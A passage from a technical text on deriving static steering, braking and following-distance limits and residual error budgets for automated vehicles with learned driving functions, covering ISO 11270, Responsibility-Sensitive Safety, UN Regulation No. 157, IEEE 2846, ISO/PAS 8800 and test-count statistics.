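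## How limits on steering, braking and distance are derived

Engineers derive a static bound by working back from a harm to the commands that could cause it. For the simplest bounds, they need only the laws of motion and an estimate of how fast a driver reacts. A bound on following distance also depends on how hard the car ahead might brake. Nobody in the car behind can know this, so engineers have to assume a value, and their choice can double the required distance.

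### Steering limits for a supervised car

When a driver supervises, a steering limit must give them enough time to notice and correct a wrong command. ISO 11270, *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), sets such limits for lane keeping assistance. The system must not cause a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s². The standard also recommends that sideways jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes, stay within 5 m/s³ when averaged over half a second.

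Suppose the network in the running example commands the sharpest turn that these limits allow. If the car reaches 3 m/s² at once, the time it takes to drift 1 metre follows from y = ½at²:

t = √(2y/a) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.8 s.

If the jerk may never exceed 5 m/s³, even for a moment, the drift takes longer:

1. The acceleration needs 3/5 = 0.6 seconds to build up. In that time, the car moves 5 × 0.6³/6 = 0.18 metres sideways and reaches a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s.
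2. The car covers the remaining 0.82 metres at the full 3 m/s². Solving 0.82 = 0.9t + 1.5t² gives about 0.5 seconds.
3. The total is about 1.1 seconds.

*Safety*, a page in the documentation of the open-source driver assistance system openpilot, gives 0.9 seconds as the time a car takes to drift 1 metre under the ISO limits. It does not show the calculation, but the half-second average would explain the figure. An average of 5 m/s³ over half a second allows the acceleration to jump by 2.5 m/s² at once if it then stays level for half a second. A car that does this and then goes to 3 m/s² drifts 1 metre in 0.88 seconds.

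The car keeps drifting after the driver reacts. After 0.8 seconds at 3 m/s², it is moving sideways at about 2.4 m/s, and a driver who countersteers equally hard needs another metre to stop the movement. The total drift of 2 metres is enough to put most cars partly into the next lane. The limits therefore rule out a violent swerve but still depend on the driver responding quickly.

The checker enforces the acceleration limit a by capping curvature at a/v², where v is the vehicle's speed. The tightest permitted turn has a radius of 133 metres at 20 m/s and about 370 metres at 33 m/s.

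The rule gives less protection in a bend. At 33 m/s, a car following a bend with a radius of 740 metres is already accelerating at 1.5 m/s² towards the inside. If a faulty command changes this to 3 m/s² towards the outside, the car accelerates away from its lane at 4.5 m/s² and drifts 1 metre in under 0.7 seconds. The checker would need the curvature of the road as an input to preserve the full 0.8 seconds.

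ISO 11270 also limits how much a lane keeping action may slow the car. The deceleration must not exceed 3 m/s², and if it exceeds 1 m/s², the car must not lose more than 5 m/s of speed. The second rule limits how long the car can keep braking at these higher rates. At a constant 3 m/s², it reaches the 5 m/s limit after about 1.7 seconds.

### Why a cap on braking is not enough

Limits on cruise control follow similar reasoning. *Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 15622, 2018) covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead. The system's deceleration is limited. Versions that operate down to standstill try to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, but the standard does not require the system to react to stationary or slow-moving objects. ISO has circulated a draft of the next edition to its members.

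A cap on braking protects the car from being hit from behind after a false alarm, but it also weakens braking that is needed. Suppose the cap is 4 m/s² and the car is travelling at 33 m/s when the network detects a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in about 70 metres. Under the cap, the car needs about 140 metres and hits the lorry at more than 60 km/h. A supervising driver can press the pedal harder, but without one, the checker has to determine when hard braking is justified.

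A cap also does not help if the network fails to brake, so engineers need a rule that requires braking below a certain distance.

### The safe following distance

The best-known rule of this kind comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind. The others concern reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding an accident whenever the car can do so without causing another.

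For the first rule, they ask how large the gap must be if the car ahead suddenly brakes. The calculation uses these quantities:

- *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ* is the response time of the rear car.
- *a* is the greatest forward acceleration of the rear car during the response time.
- *b_own* is the braking that the rear car is certain to achieve afterwards.
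- *b_lead* is the hardest braking assumed for the front car.

In the worst case, the front car brakes at *b_lead* until it stops, which takes a distance of v_f²/(2b_lead). The rear car first speeds up for *ρ* seconds, covering v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaching a speed of v_r + ρa. It then brakes at *b_own*, which takes another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_own). The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

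d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_own) − v_f²/(2b_lead).

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The four terms are 12.5, 0.25, 84.5 and 39.1 metres, so the minimum distance is about 58 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

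| Assumptions | Minimum distance at 25 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 58 m |
| Own braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 30 m |
| Response time 1 s instead of 0.5 | 78 m |
| Lead braking 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 66 m |
| Lead car can stop instantly | 97 m |

Whether 30 or 58 metres is safe depends on the brakes, the tyres and the road.

The formula can also give too short a gap if the rear car is assumed to brake harder than the front car, because its proof compares their positions only at the start and after both have stopped. Suppose engineers want a shorter gap behind slow-braking lorries and assume that the car brakes at 8 m/s² (*b_own*) and the lorry at 4 m/s² (*b_lead*). With the car at 25 m/s and the lorry at 20 m/s, the formula gives 5 metres. Two and a half seconds later, both vehicles are still moving at 10 m/s, but the car has gained more than 11 metres on the lorry and would already have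 hit it. A checker that uses the formula should therefore reject any parameters with *b_own* above *b_lead*.

The original derivation also contained a small error, which an engineer at a parts supplier found and posted on LinkedIn. Braun (2018) then published a corrected version in *Minimum safe distance*. The rule was short enough for outsiders to rework by hand.

### From a distance to a command

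Under RSS, a situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below d_min, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". For the first *ρ* seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b_own* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must not start again while the situation is dangerous.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead. Two cars must come closer than *d_min* before they can collide, and *d_min* is calculated to leave just enough room at that moment for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too small. They assume that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b_lead*.

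A checker applies the proper response as an upper limit on the acceleration command. When several vehicles are nearby, it calculates a limit for each and applies the lowest. This works because the rules never require more acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a rule requiring a car to speed up when another approaches from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

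In the running example, if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the other assumptions stay the same, it needs a gap of 95 metres behind a vehicle also travelling at 33 m/s, and 164 metres behind a stationary lorry. The checker's sensors must therefore detect the lorry from at least 164 metres away, or the car must drive more slowly.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that the RSS rule for distance along the road is safe and optimal. The paper then translated the formal model into Python, in steps that preserve the proof, to compare the model with simulated driving.

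In 2018, Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, described how to turn such a proof into a checker for a learned controller. Their example is a car approaching a fixed obstacle, with brakes that deliver a deceleration *B* and a disturbance that can reduce it by up to *d*. The gap must exceed

v²/(2(B − d)).

At 25 m/s with B = 6 m/s², the required gap is 52 metres without a disturbance and 62.5 metres with a disturbance of 1 m/s². The car may accelerate only if the gap will still be large enough after the next control interval. Otherwise it must brake.

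The ModelPlex tool derives two checks from the proof. The first tests whether the proof covers the proposed command. The second tests whether the car has just moved as the equations predict, and it will fail on ice if the equations assume a dry road. When the second check fails, Fulton and Platzer let their learning algorithm choose any action and reward it for returning to conditions that the equations cover. That may suit training in a simulator, but on a public road the failure is a reason to start the fallback, because the proof no longer justifies the command limits.

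### Limits written into regulation

Some limits come from law. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car in its lane without continuous input from the driver. It applies to roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

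Up to 60 km/h, the regulation defines the minimum following distance of a passenger car as its speed multiplied by a time gap that grows with speed:

| Speed | Time gap | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m |
| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m |

Above 60 km/h, national minimum following distances apply. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely.

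The RSS formula can test whether the time gap is long enough for this. This example assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and that the system responds in 0.75 seconds, without accelerating in the meantime. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² then needs 21.8 metres, well within the required 26.7 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 26.4 metres, which leaves almost no margin.

For a vehicle that cuts in from another lane, the regulation uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, *v_rel*. The automated car must avoid a collision if this time exceeds

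v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The formula corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 m/s². In the running example, suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s cuts in front of the automated car travelling at 33.3 m/s. The speed difference is 8.3 m/s, so the threshold is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 metres. If the gap is larger than that, the automated car has to cope.

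This is possible only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the other car keeps its speed. If the other car brakes after cutting in, 8.7 metres is far too little. For the same two speeds, RSS would require 76 metres even if the following car brakes at 6 m/s², because it allows for sudden braking by the car ahead. The UN criterion is therefore a minimum standard for recovering from another driver's mistake, not a normal following distance.

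An annex to the regulation contains two models of a competent and careful driver to help decide which collisions are preventable. The first driver brakes hard after a fixed delay. The second anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it, with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². When following another car at a steady 25 m/s, the second driver starts to brake gently if the gap falls below about 56 metres, and braking rises to 4 m/s² at about 28 metres. A checker based on this second model would correct small violations gently, whereas the RSS response is either on or off.

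The regulation also covers vehicles that the sensors cannot see. Before changing lanes with no vehicle in view behind it, the car must assume that one is approaching just beyond its sensor range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. That vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come closer than the distance the automated car travels in one second. With a speed limit of 130 km/h and the automated car at 120 km/h, the difference in speed is 11.1 m/s. Allowing 0.4 seconds before the other vehicle starts to brake, the car needs to see at least

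11.1 × 0.4 + 11.1²/(2 × 3) + 33.3 ≈ 58 m

to the rear. During the lane change itself, the system should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration beyond what the bend requires. At that rate, the first metre takes 1.4 seconds.

All these values come from the 2023 text. GRVA, the UN working party for automated vehicles, approved a further supplement for a vote in June 2026.

### Stating assumptions about other road users

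When the engineering association IEEE (2022) presented its standard IEEE 2846, it found that regulators had fixed only two assumptions about how others drive. UN Regulation No. 157 treats a situation as an emergency if the automated car must brake harder than 5 m/s², and a German rule lets the car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that developers of a safety model must consider in common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting oncoming traffic, or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For a car following another, these include the maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian near a crossing, they include maximum speed, reaction time and how quickly the person may change direction. The assumed behaviour must be "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as technically possible and occurring at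 a credible or measurable rate.

The standard gives these limits as symbols and leaves the developer to choose their values. IEEE uses published measurements of pedestrian speed to show that this can be difficult. Pedestrians on one crosswalk averaged 1.5 m/s, people crossing illegally at a junction reached 4.6 m/s, and the highest speed for a runner was 12.4 m/s. A pedestrian standing 3 metres from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s, 0.65 seconds at 4.6 m/s and 0.24 seconds at 12.4 m/s. A car at 50 km/h travels only 3.4 metres in 0.24 seconds, so a developer who assumes the highest speed would have to make the car slow almost to a standstill beside every pavement.

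IEEE's working group has since published IEEE 3321-2024, a guide to choosing and validating the values, and completed an amendment to IEEE 2846. The standard does not cover perception or prediction errors, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It does make the assumed values traceable. If a manufacturer has to state that it assumed 8 m/s² for the car ahead, a reviewer can question the number and later compare it with road measurements.

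### Safe sets computed in advance

The RSS formula describes the car only by a response time and a braking rate. Real cars also differ in sensor range, delay and how exactly they carry out commands. Engineers can account for these differences by computing a safe set. For cruise control, each state consists of the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two cars. A state belongs to the safe set if the car always has a permitted command that keeps it in the set, whatever the car ahead does within the assumed limits.

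The computation starts with every state that meets the basic requirements and removes the dangerous ones step by step:

1. Take all states in which the gap, the time gap and the speeds are within their limits.
2. Remove every state from which no command can guarantee that the next state is still in the set.
3. Repeat the second step, because each removal can leave other states without a safe successor. Stop when nothing more has to be removed.

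This is a form of reachability analysis, which calculates all the states that a system can reach from a given start. The result also gives the switching boundary that the Simplex architecture needs.

In *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, Nenchev (2025) used safe sets to check whether the same cruise control software works safely in different vehicles. The software had to keep a gap of at least 5 metres and a time gap of at least 0.9 seconds at speeds up to 130 km/h. Nenchev modelled three vehicles with different delays and sensor ranges, all able to brake at 4 m/s². To represent the delay, he extended the state to include commands that had not yet taken effect. The safe sets were lists of several thousand linear inequalities.

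He then applied a bounded model checker, a tool that examines program code for all permitted inputs at once instead of testing them individually. For every state in the safe set, every permitted acceleration of the car ahead and every permitted disturbance, the tool checks whether one step of the controller's actual C code leads to a state that is still in the set. Checking one step is enough because, as in the RSS proof, no sequence of steps can leave the set if no single step does.

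Nenchev checked a conventional controller and a small neural network. He first tested the network in selected states, then replaced it with a simplified network to run the model checker on the surrounding code, and finally analysed the original network with a specialised verification tool.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.2 s | 0.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Sensor range | 220 m | 200 m | 200 m |
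| Inequalities in the safe set | 3,642 | 9,460 | 4,199 |
| Conventional controller | Proved safe | Proved safe | Counterexample found |
| Neural network | Counterexample found | Proved safe | Counterexample found |

In every counterexample, the controller braked too weakly while the car ahead slowed as hard as the model allowed. Delay mattered more than sensor range for the network, which passed only on the vehicle with the shortest delay.

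The success with vehicle 2 shows that engineers can prove some networks safe without a checker, but that network had one hidden layer of 30 neurons and only three inputs, two speeds and a distance. A network that drives from camera images is much larger, and nobody can define its permitted inputs as ranges of three numbers. Nenchev also mentions using the safe set to supervise an existing controller, which is more practical for such a network. The checker predicts the next state from the proposed command, tests the inequalities and intervenes if one fails.

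The proof covers every state in the model, but the model assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 1 m/s², whereas the German rule allows for 10 m/s². At 130 km/h, the minimum time gap of 0.9 seconds is 32.5 metres. If the car ahead braked at 8 m/s², a following car with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² would need a gap of about 89 metres. Engineers could allow for harder braking and recompute the safe set, but Nenchev warns that large disturbances can leave it empty, meaning that no state would be safe and the car could not drive at all.

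### What reasonable assumptions give up

A common objection to designing a car for the worst case is that it will drive very slowly or stop, and an empty safe set is the extreme form of this problem. The objection is correct if "worst case" includes everything physically possible. A car in the next lane that swerves at 3 m/s² can move 3.4 metres sideways in 1.5 seconds, roughly the width of a lane, so a checker that always allowed for this could never approve driving beside another vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded on a motorway, which cannot ensure that none of the others will hit it and could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

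Some approaches assume only reasonable behaviour from other road users. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one such approach by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate the areas that other road users could reach but leave out behaviour for which those road users alone would be responsible. The planned path must stay clear of these areas. The resulting guarantees cover the next one or two seconds, and the areas grow quickly beyond that. If another car may brake or accelerate at 8 m/s², its possible positions along the road span 32 metres after 2 seconds and, at motorway speed, about four times as much after 4 seconds.

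The reply keeps the car moving but weakens the guarantee. The manufacturer promises only that the car will not cause a collision, and a passenger can be hurt just as badly in one that someone else causes. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to cars with human drivers, states that the mathematical guarantees hold when everyone complies with RSS.

In the RSS example, a wrong assumption about how hard the car ahead can brake leads to a collision. Suppose a car follows at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, calculated on the assumption that it brakes at 6 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the rear car hits it at about 35 km/h. A manufacturer that assumes 8 m/s² therefore has to estimate how often vehicles brake harder and include those cases in the remaining risk, in addition to any margin for perception errors. The definition of "reasonably foreseeable"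 in IEEE 2846 does not specify how rare a behaviour must be before a developer may ignore it.

Overestimating the car's own brakes is worse. If they deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 in the same situation, the impact speed is about 54 km/h. No other driver has behaved unreasonably, and IEEE 2846 does not cover this case because its assumptions concern other road users.

Rain can reduce the braking of both cars. If it halves both values, to 3 m/s² and 4 m/s², the minimum distance at 25 m/s rises from 30 to 47 metres. Engineers can set the parameters for the wettest road in the operational design domain, but the car then leaves long gaps in dry weather. They can also store separate values for dry and wet roads, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest. These limits are still static, but the checker needs a reliable signal that the road is wet to choose between them.

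## How much residual error may remain

A checker needs the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and sometimes the state of the road, and sensors measure all three with some error. The learned driving function also has residual error. Engineers therefore have to decide how often outputs may be wrong, and by how much. An error budget limits how often dangerous outputs may occur, and a margin in the fixed safety limit absorbs errors below a known size.

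### From a vehicle target to a network requirement

The budget for residual error starts with the harm the whole car may cause. Werling and colleagues use a "positive risk balance", meaning the car injures people less often with the system on than human drivers do in the same conditions. In their illustrative figures for traffic jams, manual driving leads to 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system has to stay below this rate by a chosen factor, and each hazardous scenario gets a share of the permitted rate.

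For a scenario that lasts only a few seconds, they calculate

injury rate = scenario rate × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury).

Suppose that once in 50 hours the car ahead steers around a vehicle standing partly in the lane, that a following car that does not react always hits the obstacle, and that one in ten such collisions is fatal. If engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, the system may fail to react in at most 10⁻⁹/(0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, or one in 2 million. Some other scenarios need no reaction. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falling between two cars in a jam would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, and they accept that risk.

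ISO/PAS 8800 starts one step lower, with the part of the target that falls to the AI system. ISO places the safety requirements in clause 9 and the choice of technology and architecture in clause 10. The work runs in this order:

1. The engineers of the surrounding vehicle system pass safety requirements down to the AI system.
2. The AI engineers refine these requirements to manage uncertainty, and define the input space, meaning the road conditions and the form of the sensor data that the network will receive.
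3. They restrict the occurrence of output insufficiencies, such as missed or misplaced objects.
4. They choose metrics and thresholds, so that a test has a clear pass mark.
5. Under clause 10, they select architectural and development measures to reach the thresholds and contain the errors that remain. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among the measures that the document recommends.

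If the network cannot meet its share of the error budget, engineers must report the shortfall to the vehicle-level process, according to Hawkins (2025) in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a British Standards Institution guide. They must do the same if the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space, for example in dry weather. The vehicle engineers can respond by excluding rain from the operational design domain, adding a sensor, tightening a static bound or taking budget from another scenario. They then pass the requirements back down to the engineers working on the network, and the cycle repeats.

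Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the vehicle target into error rates for the AI component. They find that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not explain how to do this for Level 3 cars. They also note that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends the same methods at every ASIL. The research literature has a similar gap. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points to a survey of safety requirements for learned components that does not cover how to derive them from the system's safety objectives.

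ISO/PAS 8800 is already due for replacement, and ISO marked it "to be revised" in February 2026. ISO first planned to keep it as a publicly available specification in two parts, but abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026) in March. On 7 October, ISO registered two projects for an International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) on general requirements. Later parts can refine these requirements for machine learning. The German standards institute DIN lists two companion reports begun in June, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 text remains the available guidance.

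### Stop signs and a score of 0.90

Hawkins follows a single requirement through the process. A network finds traffic signs in camera images, and the car must not drive past a stop sign. The vehicle-level analysis sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which Hawkins leaves open. From the camera's frame rate, the car's braking and the number of frames needed for a decision, engineers derive three requirements for the network:

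- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres are enough for a gentle stop from about 69 km/h, assuming a one-second delay and braking at 3 m/s². The permitted error rates can be this high because the camera records each sign many times. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, it records about 170 frames over the last 80 metres, and the network is allowed to miss the sign in about nine of them. It is also allowed to report a false sign in one frame in a hundred, or about once every three seconds. The software that processes the network's output has to filter out these false reports, for instance by waiting for several detections in a row or checking a map.

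The filtering works only if the errors are scattered. A network that misses every sign in 5% of its frames meets the per-frame requirement, but so does one that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth. With the second network, the car runs one stop sign in 20. The errors are correlated because their cause, such as a branch in front of the sign, persists from frame to frame. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats correlation between observations as the key technical problem in calculating how much repeated observations reduce the risk of missing a danger. Adding a per-sign requirement would exclude the second network.

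Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, the mean average precision. It reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes overlap the real signs. The network must score at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare and when signs are partly hidden or damaged. Engineers still have to justify that 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements. For example, they must calculate how much overlap between boxes in an image corresponds to 1.2 metres on the road.

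The test data need a similar justification. The example car drives in the UK, but its roughly 52,000 images were taken on German roads with a different camera. The engineers remove signs that do not exist in the UK, check that the cameras are comparable, and generate artificial rain because they have too few rainy images. In a robustness test with artificial haze, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is useful evidence about edited images, but engineers need real recordings to show that fog affects the network in the same way.

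### An error budget for the network and its checker

With a checker in place, engineers can divide the budget between two layers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they allow 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour and that the learned driver produces 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs per hour, or one in 10,000 hours. The checker's miss rate *m* must then satisfy

m ≤ 10⁻⁷/10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³.

The checker may let through at most one in 1,000 of the dangerous outputs that this particular network produces on the road. A checker that stops 999 out of 1,000 violent steering commands does not meet this limit if most of the network's errors are slow drifts.

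As with the fog in the earlier example, a common cause breaks this multiplication. Let *c* be the share of dangerous outputs with such a cause, and suppose that the checker misses all of these and one in 1,000 of the others. The rate of hazardous events is

10⁻⁴ × (c + (1 − c) × 10⁻³).

| Share with a common cause | Hazardous events per hour | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
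| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 101 |

A checker that missed 1% of dangerous outputs and caught all the rest would still leave the car at ten times the budget. The Littlewood-Rushby bound does not help here, because a checker with a known miss rate is certainly imperfect.

Werling and colleagues illustrate both the gain from redundancy and its weakness. A camera, a lidar and a radar each decide whether to brake for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them agree. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, one misses once and one misses twice. If the misses are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. It would take about 100,000 successful stops to show the same result by testing the complete car.

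Suppose that dense spray blinds two of the sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The probability of failure rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate. The 1,000 test encounters have a 90% chance of containing no such spray, so the engineers would probably see nothing wrong. Werling and colleagues describe possible common causes. Radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background, and rain shortens the detection distance while it lengthens the braking distance. Werling and colleagues model such links with a network of conditional probabilities for each scenario, instead of multiplying failure rates.

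The budget also makes the safety claim depend on the learned driver. A miss rate of 10⁻³ is acceptable only because the network rarely errs, so engineers also need evidence for the network's error rate of 10⁻⁴. ASIL decomposition requires the checker to meet the safety requirement by itself, and a checker that relies on a good network does not. Werling and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their sensor channels, which all keep the original ASIL B despite the redundancy because each has a known error rate. They propose that a revised standard allow a numerical analysis instead.

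In the example, the design exceeded its budget for the partly blocked lane. A simulation with 100,000 random cases gave about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, seven times the rate for human drivers across all scenarios. The car's speed mattered most. Lowering the function's overall top speed would have made it much less useful, and reacting to detections sooner would have caused more false braking. The engineers therefore set a fixed limit on how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the neighbouring lanes, which made up for errors that better perception could not remove in time.

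### A QM rating does not make a component harmless

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that components rated QM belong in this analysis even though they carry no safety requirement under ISO 26262. In their example, a Level 2 system lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on motorways, and a learned perception component decides whether the car is on one. If the component mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself, it may offer hands-off driving there, and the driver may accept.

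Abbaspour and colleagues rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6 and therefore give QM. Under ISO 21448, however, engineers have to assess the residual risk no matter how rarely the car drives on such roads, because people could be hurt and the situation is not controllable in general. The QM rating also depends on the driver judging whether the road is suitable, although the car has just indicated that it is.

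For this component, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest an accuracy of at least 99% and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second condition is much stricter, because at five classifications per second, a 1% error rate would mean 180 false classifications an hour. They also give a target of at most 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is 10⁻³ per kilometre, so to meet the target, the driver and the other safeguards would have to prevent harm in 999 of 1,000 cases. If tests show a higher risk than the target, engineers tighten the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence needed to stay in hands-off mode from 0.80 to 0.85.

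The example shows that a QM component can cause a hazard, but not how large the risk is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptable level. A learned driver that engineers rate QM because an ASIL D checker monitors it can also cause a hazard. Engineers still have to use ISO 21448 to assess its slow drifts within the steering limit.

### Turning a perception error into distance

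Engineers do not have to count errors that a fixed limit can allow for. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) suggests using separate variables for the perceived and true values of a target location, making an assumption about the difference between them and deriving the margin from that assumption. The same reasoning works for the gap to the vehicle ahead. If the car may overestimate the gap by up to 1 metre, the checker adds 1 metre to the safe distance.

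Errors in speed cost more. With the first set of values used above for the safe-distance formula, a car following another at 25 m/s needs 58 metres. Measurement errors increase this as follows:

| Largest error | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 58 m |
| Gap measured 1 m too long | 59 m |
| Gap measured 5% too long | 61 m |
| Speed of the car ahead measured 1 m/s too high | 61 m |
| Own speed measured 1 m/s too low | 65 m |
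| The 1 m error and both speed errors together | 69 m |

The guarantee holds as long as the errors stay within these limits. It does not require a separate failure rate for them or depend on whether they share a cause, because the last row already assumes that all three occur at once. The drawback is a longer gap on every journey, including those with perfect measurements.

Many measurement errors have no firm maximum. If the error in the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33 metres, a margin of 1 metre covers three standard deviations, and the car still overestimates the gap by more than the margin about once in 740 measurements. A margin of 1.33 metres reduces this to about once in 30,000. The distribution may also fail to describe the largest errors, so Werling and colleagues treat extreme outliers as failures and estimate their probability separately.

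The extreme case is a pedestrian whom the system fails to detect. The checker has no distance to which it can add a safety margin, and because the person could be anywhere, no margin would be enough unless the car stood still. Engineers have to either count such misses in the error budget or limit the car's speed so that it can stop within the guaranteed range of an independent sensor.

A late detection lies between these cases. At 60 km/h, with a half-second delay before braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 28 metres to stop. If the car detects an obstacle at 24 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h. The impact speed rises to about 39 km/h if detection occurs at 20 metres, and to 60 km/h if the car never detects the obstacle. Werling and colleagues therefore record the detection distance. A pass-or-fail test at 28 metres would count all three collisions as equally bad.

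The residual error budget need not include every miss. *The missing link* (2021) groups misperceptions into patterns, such as all frames in which the network misses a vehicle within 20 metres, and bases the safety argument only on the hazardous patterns. Missing a distant vehicle may do no harm if the network detects it in time.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a more direct test, which compares the actions that the RSS rules permit in the scene the car perceives with those they permit in the true scene. An action permitted only in the perceived scene reveals a dangerous error. The test can also use the perception system's confidence. If the true scene lies within a set of possible scenes with a probability of 99%, an action that is safe in all of them is safe with a probability of at least 99%. This depends on the confidence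 being accurate, and an undetected pedestrian may be missing from every scene in the set.

### How many tests a miss rate needs

Suppose the checker has passed a series of tests without a miss. A simple formula gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

1. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability to 5%: (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
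3. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It also applies to driving time, where *T* hours without an event give an upper bound of about 3/T per hour. For the error budget above, it gives:

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Checker misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous outputs | 3,000 challenges |
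| Network produces at most 10⁻⁴ dangerous outputs per hour | 30,000 hours |
| Complete car has at most 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour | 30 million hours |

A fleet of 1,000 test cars would have to drive continuously for more than three years to complete 30 million hours, and a change to the software could invalidate the result. Testing the two layers separately takes much less testing overall. If engineers want 95% confidence in both claims together, they can require 97.5% for each, which takes about 3,700 challenges and 37,000 hours. At 95% confidence for each claim, a single miss in the first test raises its requirement from 3,000 challenges to about 4,700.

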